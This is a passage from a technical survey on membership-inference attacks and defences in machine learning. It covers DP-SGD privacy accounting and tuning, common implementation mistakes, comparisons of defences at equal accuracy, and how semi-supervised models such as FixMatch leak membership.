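Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, found an approximation simple enough to work out by hand. Let $p=B/N$ be the chance that a step uses the patient's record, and let $z$ be the noisy sum in the direction of the patient's gradient, minus everyone else's contribution and divided by $\sigma C$. If the record is not in the training data, $z$ comes from a standard bell curve. If it is, $z$ comes from the same curve with probability $1-p$, and from a curve shifted by $1/\sigma$ with probability $p$. The value $z$ is then

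$$r=1+p(w-1),\qquad w=e^{z/\sigma-1/(2\sigma^2)}$$

times as likely with the record as without it. When the record is absent, $w$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of $e^{1/\sigma^2}-1$. For small $p$,

$$\ln r\approx p(w-1)-\tfrac12p^2(w-1)^2$$

This has a variance of about $v=p^2(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)$ and a mean of about $-v/2$.

Over $T$ steps the logarithms add up. By the central limit theorem, their total is close to a bell curve with variance $Tv$ and mean $-Tv/2$. In the guessing game with parameter μ, the same logarithm has variance $\mu^2$ and mean $-\mu^2/2$. Setting $\mu^2=Tv$ gives

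$$\mu\approx\frac{B}{N}\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)}$$

For the run of 10,000 steps that Abadi and colleagues analysed, μ is 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.94 instead of 1.26. The formula is an approximation for long runs, not an upper limit, so it is useful for planning, but developers should use an accountant to calculate the guarantee they publish. The formula also assumes that each record enters each batch independently. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives a different formula for random batches of a fixed size.

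When σ is large, $e^{1/\sigma^2}-1$ is close to $1/\sigma^2$, so σ has to be about $B\sqrt T/(N\mu)$. DP-SGD divides the noise by $B$ along with the gradients, which leaves each coordinate of the averaged gradient with noise of about

$$\frac{\sigma C}{B}\approx\frac{C\sqrt T}{N\mu}$$

With 50,000 records, 2,500 steps and a μ of 1, the noise is $50C/50{,}000$, or $0.001C$. Doubling the number of records would halve the noise, and quadrupling the number of steps would double it.

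The batch size has dropped out, but only because σ is large. Without that simplification, the same training set, number of steps and μ give:

| Batch size | Noise multiplier σ | Noise per coordinate | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.60 | 0.0023C | 13 |
| 1,024 | 1.22 | 0.0012C | 51 |
| 4,096 | 4.16 | 0.0010C | 205 |
| 16,384 | 16.4 | 0.0010C | 819 |

Going from 256 to 1,024 halves the noise, while going from 4,096 to 16,384 mainly costs computing time. (The approximation is least reliable for the first row.)

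DP-SGD adds separate noise to every parameter, so even a noise level of $0.001C$ adds up in a large model. With a million parameters, the whole noise vector has a length of about $C$, which is the maximum length of the gradient any record can contribute. Many researchers concluded that DP-SGD would work badly on large models. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) showed in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that large standard networks can do well if developers tune them for private training.

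### Choices that raise accuracy

De and colleagues added one change at a time to a 40-layer network for CIFAR-10. They kept ε at 8 throughout and measured accuracy on images they had held out:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 256 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 augmentations per image | 78.4% |
| Averaged weights | 79.7% |

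Deep networks are easier to train if they rescale the values that pass from layer to layer. Most image networks used to do this with batch normalisation, which rescales each image's values by the mean and spread of the whole batch. One record can then change every other record's gradient, so clipping each gradient separately no longer limits that record's influence. The starting network in the table therefore had no normalisation. Group normalisation uses only values from the same image, so it restores most of the benefit without mixing records. Weight standardisation also avoids mixing records, because it rescales the network's weights instead.

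Augmentation trains a model on altered copies of the images, usually one random copy of each image per step. Under DP-SGD this lowered accuracy, probably because the copies make the gradients more variable. De and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of 16 copies of each image and clipped the average. Averaging gives a steadier gradient, and each image still contributes no more than $C$. Clipping the 16 gradients separately would have let one image contribute up to $16C$.

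Averaging the weights over recent steps cancels some of the noise. This doesn't weaken privacy, because the standard guarantee already covers the model after every step.

The largest gains usually come from starting with a network already trained on public data. It has learned useful features, so training on the private data only has to adapt them. Developers can also train just the last layer, which leaves far fewer parameters to add noise to. When De and colleagues adapted a network to CIFAR-100 with an ε of 1, training only the last layer gave 70.3% accuracy and training every layer gave 67.4%. With an ε of 8, training every layer was better, reaching 81.8% compared with 77.6%.

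The number of steps also needs tuning. In ordinary training, more steps nearly always fit the training data better, but under a fixed privacy budget, each extra step requires more noise at every step. With batches of 4,096 and an ε of 8, De and colleagues got the best accuracy at a σ of about 3 and about 2,500 steps. The formula gives a μ of about 1.6 for these settings, or an ε of about 7.4, close to the 8 from their Rényi accountant. The best number of steps rose roughly in proportion to ε. They also found that dropout and weight decay (a form of L2 regularisation) lowered accuracy, so measures that reduce leakage from an ordinary classifier can make a DP-SGD model less accurate.

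These choices do not help on every dataset. Mokhtari and colleagues tried them on chest X-rays and retina photographs, at an ε of 3. Normalisation usually helped. Larger batches helped in 80% of the X-ray experiments but not on the retina photographs. The retina training set has only about 35,000 images, so with the number of passes fixed at 20, raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 cut training from about 690 steps to about 170. Multiple augmentations generally helped with X-rays and hurt with retinas, and averaging the weights helped only sometimes. A hospital should therefore test each part of the CIFAR-10 recipe on its own data.

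### Common faults

The most common mistake is to sample batches one way and calculate the privacy guarantee for another. Privacy accounting usually assumes that each record enters each batch independently, which is known as Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the data and cuts them into batches of equal size, so every record appears exactly once per pass. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled the data, for efficiency, but analysed the method as if they had sampled independently.

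In the example with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, developers who shuffle the data would report an ε of 1.96, but Chua and colleagues showed that the true value is above 10.99. Going through the data in a fixed order, without shuffling, gives almost exactly the same figure. The true ε is higher partly because, with fixed batches, the steps that don't contain the patient's record can help an attacker work out which step does.

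Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited shuffled training with planted gradients. On a dataset of clothing images with a claimed ε of 1, they measured an ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000, the latter consistent with the claim. Some programs split the data into batches first and then shuffle only the order of the batches, and with this method a claimed ε of 0.1 was actually at least 1. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and strong attackers, but a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to cover those cases too.

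If every batch in a run is exactly the same size, the run probably did not use Poisson sampling. Opacus, a library for private training, offers Poisson sampling, but it is slow for datasets too large to fit in memory. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, show how to do it at scale by spreading the work over many machines. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), however, many large-scale implementations still shuffle the data instead.

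Any layer that mixes records, such as batch normalisation, breaks the privacy guarantee without causing an obvious failure in training. Developers can test for mixing by changing one record in a batch and recalculating the gradients. If any other record's gradient changes, the network is mixing records.

Clipping the batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient also removes the privacy guarantee. Calculating separate gradients is slow, so one possible sign of this mistake is that private training runs as fast as ordinary training. De and colleagues found that calculating them made each update of one large network about nine times slower.

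Developers often try many settings on the private data but report only the final run's ε. The earlier runs also use some of the privacy budget, because the choice of settings depends on the data. If a hospital tries ten settings with a μ of 0.5 each, the combined μ is at most about 1.6, which raises ε from 2 to about 7.5. The privacy loss from publishing only the best model may be lower, but it isn't zero. De and colleagues state that they left tuning out of their budget. Tuning on similar public data avoids the problem. Preparing the data can also use some of the budget. Mokhtari and colleagues added noise to the means and variances they used to rescale their features, because these came from private records.

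Private records can also get into the public pretraining data. De and colleagues disclosed that in an earlier version of their work, they had removed copies of the private test images from this data but not of the private training images. DP-SGD does not protect a record that the network has already been trained on without it. Developers should search the public data for exact and near duplicates of private records before training.

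A badly set learning rate can make DP-SGD look much worse than it is, though it doesn't weaken privacy. If most gradients are longer than 1 and a developer lowers $C$ from 1 to 0.1 without changing the learning rate, the updates and their noise both become ten times smaller, and the model hardly learns. The training loss then falls very slowly, but recovers when the developer raises the learning rate tenfold. De and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the clipped gradients and the noise by $C$, so that changing the clipping norm no longer changes the scale of the update.

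### When only the final model is released

Standard accountants assume that the attacker sees every intermediate model, so they can overstate the privacy loss when developers release only the last one. Researchers have proved tighter guarantees for that case, but only under extra assumptions. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the training loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient never changes abruptly as the parameters move, and that each step ends by pulling the parameters back into a region of limited size. Under these assumptions, noise from later steps gradually masks the effect of earlier steps, and the privacy loss eventually stops growing however long training continues. Several earlier proofs of this kind needed a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have.

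The result is probably of little use for ordinary training runs. Leaving out constant factors, the limit that Liang and colleagues prove stops growing after about

$$NB\left(\frac{(1+\eta L)D}{\eta C}\right)^2$$

steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ measures how fast the gradient can change and $D$ is the size of the region. Even if one full-length gradient could carry the parameters all the way across the region, that would be at least $NB$ steps. With 50,000 records and batches of 4,096, $NB$ is about 200 million, compared with the 2,500 steps in the example. Before that point, their general limit also shrinks more slowly with the size of the dataset than the standard one does. They prove a stronger version, but it requires a noise multiplier above 8, among other conditions. For now, developers should budget as if the attacker could see every step.

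### Spreading noise across layers

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every parameter, but some layers reveal more about membership than others. This matters for services that return a layer's internal values to other programs. In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first attack each layer of a shadow model trained on public data to measure how much it leaks. During private training, they then shrink the part of each gradient that belongs to the leakiest layers and enlarge the rest, so that the whole gradient keeps its clipped length. Because the noise stays the same, it is stronger relative to the gradient in the layers that leak most.

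On CIFAR-10, with a stated ε of 8, this lowered attack accuracy on the most exposed layer from 69.8% to 67.9% but raised it on the first layer from 57.0% to 59.0%. Results were similar on three other image datasets, with drops of 1.7 to 2.9 points at the most exposed layer. Classification accuracy stayed within about two points of the most accurate alternative.

However, the privacy proof has a gap, because the method calculates the layers' weights from the batch's own gradients before adding any noise. A record with a very long gradient in one layer could therefore change the weights, and with them every other record's contribution to the sum. Meng and colleagues prove only that each record's own contribution has length at most $C$, which is the same mistake as clipping gradients one by one in a network with batch normalisation. The measured drop in leakage may well be real, but the stated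 ε doesn't follow from the proof. Calculating the weights from public data alone would close the gap.

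## What each defence costs, compared at equal accuracy

### The price of DP-SGD

At the privacy budgets researchers usually report, DP-SGD greatly reduces an image classifier's accuracy unless the classifier is pretrained on public data. Without public data, De and colleagues' 40-layer network reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10's test images at an ε of 8, while Aerni and colleagues' undefended 16-layer network reached 94.1%. Stricter budgets reduce accuracy further. Even with a pretrained network, tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowered De and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 accuracy by 11.5 percentage points.

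Differential privacy similarly makes language models less useful. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy at an ε of 2. Google judged it about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so people whose writing fills many sequences have weaker protection.

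Private training at these budgets also takes more computation. The CIFAR-10 recipe of De and colleagues makes about 205 passes through the data with 16 altered copies of each image per pass, or about 3,300 gradients per image. The undefended classifier of Aerni and colleagues needed 200. Each private update is also slower because it computes gradients separately for each image.

The accuracy loss is largest for rare groups, and part of this follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a classifier chooses among ten diagnoses, and would be right about a certain rare disorder 10% of the time if nobody in its training data had it. Now put $k$ patients with the disorder into the data. Removing them again takes $k$ steps between neighbouring datasets, so if δ is negligible, the chance of a correct diagnosis can be at most the smaller of

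$$0.1\,e^{k\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.9\,e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

| Patients with the disorder in the training data | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 27% | 74% |
| 2 | 27% | 74% | 98% |
| 3 | 45% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 93% | 99% | over 99.9% |

No private training method can exceed these ceilings, and DP-SGD will usually fall well short of them. Clipping makes the model learn less from the records it predicts worst, and the noise is as large for a group of five as for a group of five thousand. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed the effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). Their privately trained gender classifier was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was larger than when the same classifier was trained without privacy.

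### The price of adversarial regularisation

Adversarial regularisation seems less burdensome than differential privacy. Nasr and colleagues' classifiers lost at most 4.4 points of accuracy, but the film-review classifier in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* lost 15.4, so the loss cannot be assumed to be small for every dataset. Training the simulated attacker takes extra computation, though probably less than computing DP-SGD's separate gradients. The developers can discard the attacker after training, so predictions take the same computation as they would without the defence.

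The reference set that adversarial regularisation needs is easy to overlook when comparing the defences. Developers using DP-SGD could add those records to their training data. If the reference set is as large as the training set, this would halve the noise they need for the same guarantee. A fair comparison would therefore let DP-SGD train on the reference records as well.

*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* also proposes a single score for weighing privacy against accuracy. It takes the average drop in the success of six attacks and subtracts the drop in the classifier's accuracy. In percentage points, three of the defences scored:

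| Data | Adversarial regularisation | RelaxLoss | HAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet-10 | −2.4 | 1.0 | −5.1 |
| Film reviews | −11.6 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

By this measure, adversarial regularisation did more harm than good on two of the three datasets. But the score weights a point of classifier accuracy and a point of attack accuracy equally, and there is no particular reason to do so. It is also only as reliable as the attacks used to compute it. HAMP reduced all six attacks on CIFAR-10 to exactly 50% accuracy, but none of them was a label-only attack, the kind Aerni and colleagues used to get past HAMP. Comparing leakage at a fixed classifier accuracy avoids the need for a weighting, though it still needs strong attacks.

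### A strict ε for one side only

Published comparisons rarely compare defences at equal accuracy. Aerni and colleagues reviewed the original evaluations of the five defences and found that none included a DP-SGD classifier with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Researchers typically held DP-SGD to an ε of 8 or less, then reported that their own method was more accurate.

DP-SGD's lower accuracy is unsurprising because it provides a guarantee against every possible attack, whereas adversarial regularisation provides none. That guarantee accounts for most of the difference in accuracy, so developers can't use the difference to judge which method leaks less to attacks that people can actually carry out.

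If adversarial regularisation is judged by how well it resists attacks, DP-SGD should be judged the same way. This means reducing DP-SGD's noise until the two classifiers are equally accurate, whatever the formal ε, and then attacking both. The resulting ε is too large to give a useful guarantee, but clipping and noise still limit each record's influence on the model. Aerni and colleagues note that some real deployments already use an ε of around 50.

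### Five defences against DP-SGD on CIFAR-10

Aerni and colleagues used their protocol of canaries and adapted attacks to compare five defences at equal accuracy. These were HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA and two methods that limit how directly the final classifier learns from the private records.

One of these is data-free distillation. The developers train a teacher model on the private data, then train a generator to produce synthetic images that suit the teacher. A student model learns only from the synthetic images and the teacher's predictions on them, and they release the student. The other is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from images without their labels, and a simple classifier then learns to predict the labels from those features. Aerni and colleagues tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

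Where a defence had privacy settings to adjust, they generally chose the most private ones that kept accuracy at 88% or more. They tuned DP-SGD to the same target, and then made versions with higher accuracy. The last two columns give the share of members that attacks identified at a 0.1% false positive rate:

| Defence | Accuracy | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
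| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| **DP-SGD, medium accuracy** | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| **DP-SGD, high accuracy** | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| **DP-SGD, very high accuracy** | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

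(The figures for ordinary images come from plain LiRA. For self-supervised learning, the canary attack could also inspect the network's internal features, which gave it more access than the attacks on the other defences had.)

At about 88% accuracy, even the best of the other defences, HAMP, exposed more than ten times as many canaries as DP-SGD.

Accuracies match a little less closely in the comparison with the high-accuracy version of DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues report that every rival of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD. The 5.5 figure is for SELENA, which was 1.8 points more accurate. Data-free distillation was only 0.7 points more accurate than DP-SGD, and it exposed 7.6 times as many canaries. It had looked like the most private rival on ordinary images, presumably because people expect synthetic images to hide the originals.

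DP-SGD lost most of its advantage when Aerni and colleagues pushed for more accuracy. They were aiming for 92%, and gaining the last 0.7 points to reach 91.8% raised leakage from 9.5% to 63.2%. DP-SGD was then only slightly better than data-free distillation, and worse than SELENA on both accuracy and leakage.

SELENA's 52.7% probably understates its leakage, however. Its canaries leak through near-copies elsewhere in the training data, and in this test each near-copy was present only half the time, which capped the attack at around 50%. When the researchers kept a mislabelled copy of every canary in the training data, the attack identified 99.7% of the canaries. They admit that this set-up is not entirely realistic, since they found no such pair in CIFAR-10. Either way, neither method is suitable for sensitive data at this accuracy.

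### What a huge ε leaves in place

The settings of the three DP-SGD versions help explain how a model can have a meaningless ε and still leak little:

| | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.2 | 0.00625 | 0.003125 |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 64 | 64 |
| Noise per coordinate of the averaged gradient | 0.0001C | 0.0001C | 0.00005C |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 16 | 25 |
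| ε at δ = 0.00001 | about 3,558 | about 180 million | about 1.1 billion |
| Canaries identified | 2.7% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The medium and high versions add the same amount of noise to the averaged gradient, yet the formal ε is about 50,000 times larger for the high version. The privacy accounting is based on an attacker who sees every update and knows everyone else's gradients. With σ at 0.00625, a record with a full-length gradient shifts the noisy sum by 160 standard deviations whenever it is in the batch, so this attacker would detect it. A real attacker sees only the finished model, which combines about 12,500 updates. Leakage rose from 2.7% to 9.5%, a far smaller increase than the one in ε.

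Beyond a certain point, ε is a poor guide to practical leakage, so developers who use DP-SGD with a larger ε have to rely on attacks, which give only a lower bound on leakage. Aerni and colleagues attacked DP-SGD with three kinds of canary and reported the worst result. They used standard LiRA because they knew of no adapted attack that does better against a finished DP-SGD model, though someone may yet find one.

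Used like this, DP-SGD also needs relatively little compute. The high-accuracy version made 16 passes with 8 altered copies of each image, so it calculated 128 gradients per image. The undefended classifier calculated 200, though each DP-SGD gradient takes longer. SELENA has to train 25 models before it starts on the final one. Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD's compute use was close to the lowest among the defences they tested. An organisation can also use the same software with a lot of noise where it needs a guarantee and a little where it only wants less memorisation.

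The comparison lacks one baseline, an ordinary classifier with strong measures against overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez trained such classifiers to 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and LiRA identified 2.7% of their members at a 0.1% false positive rate. The high-accuracy DP-SGD model had a similar rate on ordinary images, 2.2%, but was three percentage points less accurate. If only average leakage mattered, ordinary regularisation would look like the better defence. I expect it to do much worse on mislabelled canaries, because nothing in it limits the influence of a single record, but these figures don't show whether it does.

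### Adversarial regularisation under the same attacks

Aerni and colleagues left adversarial regularisation out of their comparison, along with MemGuard and some other well-known defences, because earlier researchers had circumvented them.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who were among those researchers, also ran their label-only attacks on models trained with differential privacy. Only differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation stopped all their attacks, and private training did so even when ε was too large to give a useful guarantee. Their experiments predate LiRA, so they don't show how the two defences compare at a very low false positive rate.

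Adversarial regularisation and DP-SGD can be compared indirectly through a third defence, RelaxLoss. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, RelaxLoss gave about the same protection as adversarial regularisation and kept three more points of accuracy. Under the stronger tests of Aerni and colleagues, RelaxLoss exposed 74.1% of canaries, against 2.7% for DP-SGD at almost the same accuracy. Adversarial regularisation would have to protect canaries far better than RelaxLoss does to compete with DP-SGD. That seems unlikely, since its penalty is an average over members, but the two sets of tests used different networks and attacks.

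### Image generators and forecasting models

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) tested DP-SGD on diffusion models. These models learn to predict the noise added to real images, then generate new images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

Do and Alabi worked out that a perfectly trained network would reconstruct a noisy image as a weighted average of the training images, with most of the weight on the closest ones. That average matches the original image for a member but usually differs from it for a non-member, and earlier attacks were based on this error. But a non-member surrounded by similar training images can also be close to their average, so the new attack also estimates how spread out the contributing images are. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, it identified 47% of members at a 1% false positive rate with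 11 queries per image, while no earlier attack in the comparison got above 17%.

They then trained models on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, with and without DP-SGD, and ran five attacks on each:

| Training | AUC of the new attack | Members identified at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9% | 22.4% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 51.5% | 1.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 51.7% | 0.4% |

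The other four attacks also fell to about the level of guessing. This is encouraging because the new attack was much stronger than the others before the defence. However, Do and Alabi do not report how good the private models' images were, so the attacks may have failed because the models learned too little to leak anything.

The planning formula for DP-SGD suggests this worry is justified. With 1,000 images, at least 500 steps and an ε of 10 (a μ of 2), each coordinate of the averaged gradient needs noise of at least about 0.011C. If the network had about 35 million parameters, like the smaller ones elsewhere in the paper, the whole noise vector would be about 66 times as long as the longest gradient an image can contribute. The experiment shows that DP-SGD stops the attack, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting image generator is usable.

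Forecasting models make defence harder in a different way, because one person can supply thousands of records. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next moments of a patient's brain activity. They trained each model on recordings from 20 people, cut into 14,881 overlapping windows per person, and stopped training early to limit overfitting.

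Against the more accurate of two model designs trained on brain recordings, a version of LiRA identified 7.4% of the training windows at a 0.1% false positive rate. When the attacker combined all of a person's windows, it identified every member with no false positives in all five repeats. Against models that forecast household electricity use, it identified 2.2% of windows and 48% of households. These attackers could train shadow models on data from the people they were targeting. Without that advantage, the best attack on the brain recordings identified 42% of the people.

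A guarantee for a single window is nearly useless to these patients. A guarantee for the whole person would require clipping each person's total contribution, so the noise formula would use the number of people, 20, instead of the number of records, almost 300,000. For the same μ and number of steps, the noise would have to be about 15,000 times as large. The only realistic remedy is data from far more people. Johansson and colleagues found that, even without a defence, their attacks weakened when they increased the number of individuals.

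### Why the last points of accuracy are so expensive

DP-SGD's sudden rise in leakage near 92% accuracy might be due to poor tuning, but there is a theoretical reason to expect something like it. Aerni and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Vitaly Feldman that when data contain many rare cases, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to be as accurate as possible.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 patients, and 20% of patients have one of 2,000 rare disorders, each affecting one patient in 10,000. By chance, about 740 of the disorders will appear exactly once in the training data. Together they will affect about 7.4% of future patients. The classifier can diagnose those patients correctly only if it learns from the single example of their disorder.

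A learning algorithm can't tell which single examples are worth learning. An odd record might be the only case of a real disorder or just a labelling error. Memorising an error usually does little harm, because few future patients will resemble it, while ignoring a real case means misdiagnosing everyone else who has the disorder. The most accurate policy is therefore to memorise every odd record. But then the classifier's prediction for each of these patients depends heavily on whether their record was in the training data, and LiRA uses this dependence to infer membership.

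The ceilings for rare groups show how much accuracy a classifier loses by not memorising. With ten possible diagnoses and an ε of 1, a private classifier can be right at most 27% of the time about a disorder it has seen once. Its overall accuracy is at least 5.4 points lower than that of a classifier that gets all patients with such disorders right, and no improvement to DP-SGD could recover those points from the same data at the same ε.

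More data could help. With 40,000 patients, only about 150 of the disorders would appear exactly once, and they would affect 1.5% of future patients. Public data can also help if the model is trained on rare cases from it before being trained on any private records. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Jebreel and Sánchez built on public data reached 97.0% accuracy, while LiRA identified only 0.5% of members. That accuracy is well above the level at which DP-SGD failed without public data, so 92% is not a natural limit for CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues treat the link between their result and Feldman's proof as a hypothesis.

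### A proved limit on DP-SGD

Feldman's argument applies to any training method. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a limit that is specific to DP-SGD. They consider a single pass through shuffled data, divided into $M$ batches. Their measure of leakage, κ, is the greatest distance between the attacker's trade-off curve and the line for random guessing. They show that at least one of these must hold:

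$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \kappa\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt8}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right)$$

A simple attack gives the same numbers. The attacker sees every noisy update, subtracts the other records' contributions, divides by the standard deviation of the noise, and answers "member" if any result exceeds a cutoff of $\sqrt{2\ln M}$. If the target's record is absent, the results are $M$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and the largest is unlikely to exceed the cutoff. If the record is present with a full-length gradient, one draw shifts up by $1/\sigma$. When σ is below the threshold, that draw exceeds the cutoff more than half the time.

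Since the best attack's accuracy is $\frac12+\kappa/\sqrt2$, the limit is easy to translate:

| Steps in the pass | Noise multiplier needed to avoid the limit | Attack accuracy if the noise is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | at least 71.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | at least 72.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | at least 72.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | at least 73.1% |

Developers can't avoid the threshold by taking more steps, because it falls too slowly. Ertan and van Dijk report that noise at this level substantially lowers accuracy in realistic training, and call it a critical bottleneck.

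This limit is more restrictive for small batches. One pass over 50,000 images in batches of 50 takes 1,000 steps, and the threshold σ of 0.27 adds noise of about 0.005C to each coordinate of the averaged gradient. With batches of 4,096, a pass takes only 12 steps. The threshold rises to about 0.45, but dividing by the larger batch reduces the noise to about 0.0001C, the level at which Aerni and colleagues still reached 88% and 91% accuracy. The limit is therefore a strong argument against small batches and a weaker one against DP-SGD itself. Meeting the threshold doesn't make a model private, because it only rules out this lower bound on leakage, and further passes through the data add to the privacy loss.

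The proof also assumes an attacker who can inspect every update. Ertan and van Dijk extend it to independently sampled batches, up to a constant factor, but stress that the limit comes from this assumption, not from the algorithm. All three DP-SGD models in the CIFAR-10 comparison had noise multipliers below the threshold for a shuffled pass. An attacker watching their training could therefore have done serious damage, even though LiRA identified only 2.7% of the canaries from the finished medium-accuracy model.

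## How models trained with few labels leak membership

The classifiers in the earlier comparisons learned from fully labelled training data. In medicine, labels are often expensive because, for example, a radiologist has to look at each X-ray. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled records are still training data, so an attacker can try to identify the people behind them too, and there are usually far more of them.

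### How FixMatch learns from an unlabelled image

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combَined two older ideas. The classifier labels images itself and trains on those pseudo-labels, and it also learns to give the same answer for differently altered copies of an image. With 40 labelled images from CIFAR-10, four per class, the classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, and with 250 it reached 94.9%.

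Each training step works like this:

1. Draw 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones, which is seven unlabelled images for each labelled one.
2. Alter the labelled images lightly, with a random flip or a shift of up to an eighth of the image's size, and calculate the usual loss against their labels.
3. Alter each unlabelled image lightly and get the classifier's prediction. If the largest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image in this step.
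4. Alter each accepted image again, this time heavily, for example by distorting its colours and blanking out a patch. Calculate the loss on this view against the pseudo-label.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the sum of the two average losses.

With $B$ labelled images in the batch, the total loss is

$$\frac1B\sum_{\text{labelled}}-\ln p_y\;+\;\frac{1}{7B}\sum_{\text{accepted}}-\ln p_{\hat y}$$

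where $p_y$ is the probability of the true label and $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability that the classifier gives the pseudo-label on the heavily altered view. The second part divides by all the unlabelled images in the batch, including the ignored ones. It therefore starts small and grows as the classifier becomes confident about more images.

Suppose a hospital trains this way on chest X-rays, and one unlabelled X-ray comes up at three points in training. These numbers are invented:

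| | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of pneumonia, light view | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Accepted? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of pneumonia, heavy view | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Loss from this X-ray | 0 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The X-ray has no effect early in training. Midway through, it starts to push the classifier towards answering "pneumonia" even when the image is badly distorted. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the patient has pneumonia, so a wrong pseudo-label affects the classifier as strongly as a correct one.

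After thousands of such steps, the classifier's predictions on this X-ray are very confident and hardly change when someone alters the image. This is also true to some extent for X-rays the classifier has never seen, which is why the method works. An attacker can use any difference between its behaviour on training X-rays and unseen ones to infer whether an X-ray was in the training set.

### An attack that compares altered views

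He, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Leak*, designed an attack around this difference. They tested it on FixMatch and two related methods: UDA, which trains on a sharpened version of the whole prediction vector instead of a single class, and FlexMatch, which adjusts the confidence threshold for each class during training. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house-number photographs, with 500 to 4,000 labelled images. For the two CIFAR datasets, each target classifier had 15,000 training images in total.

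To test one image, the attacker makes ten lightly altered views and ten heavily altered ones, and gets the target's prediction for each. The attacker then measures the distances between predictions among the light views, among the heavy views, and between the light and heavy views, which gives three sets of 100 distances. A small neural network trained using a shadow model takes the sorted distances and classifies the image as a member or non-member.

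This attack had an AUC of 0.780 against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels. Using 100 views of each kind instead of ten raised the AUC only to 0.806, so ten is enough for most purposes. The best earlier attack, a neural network that takes a single prediction vector as input, reached 0.722. The new attack also had the highest overall AUC on the other datasets and training methods.

The attack works almost as well without heavy alterations. When He and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 classifier using only flips and crops for all twenty views, the AUC was 0.876, against 0.880 with their usual heavy alterations. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly how the developers altered their images.

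### Why the overfitting gap stays near zero

Leakage rose steadily as the classifiers trained, but their overfitting gap stayed close to zero throughout. He and colleagues conclude that overfitting, at least as researchers usually measure it, does not make these models leak.

The gap is small partly because it compares accuracy against the true labels, and FixMatch trains without the true labels of 14,500 of its 15,000 members. On CIFAR-100 with 500 labels, the model classified 27.6% of unseen images correctly. If it did equally well on the unlabelled members and got every labelled one right, its accuracy over the whole training set would be about 30%, a gap of 2.4 points, however thoroughly it had memorised the unlabelled images.

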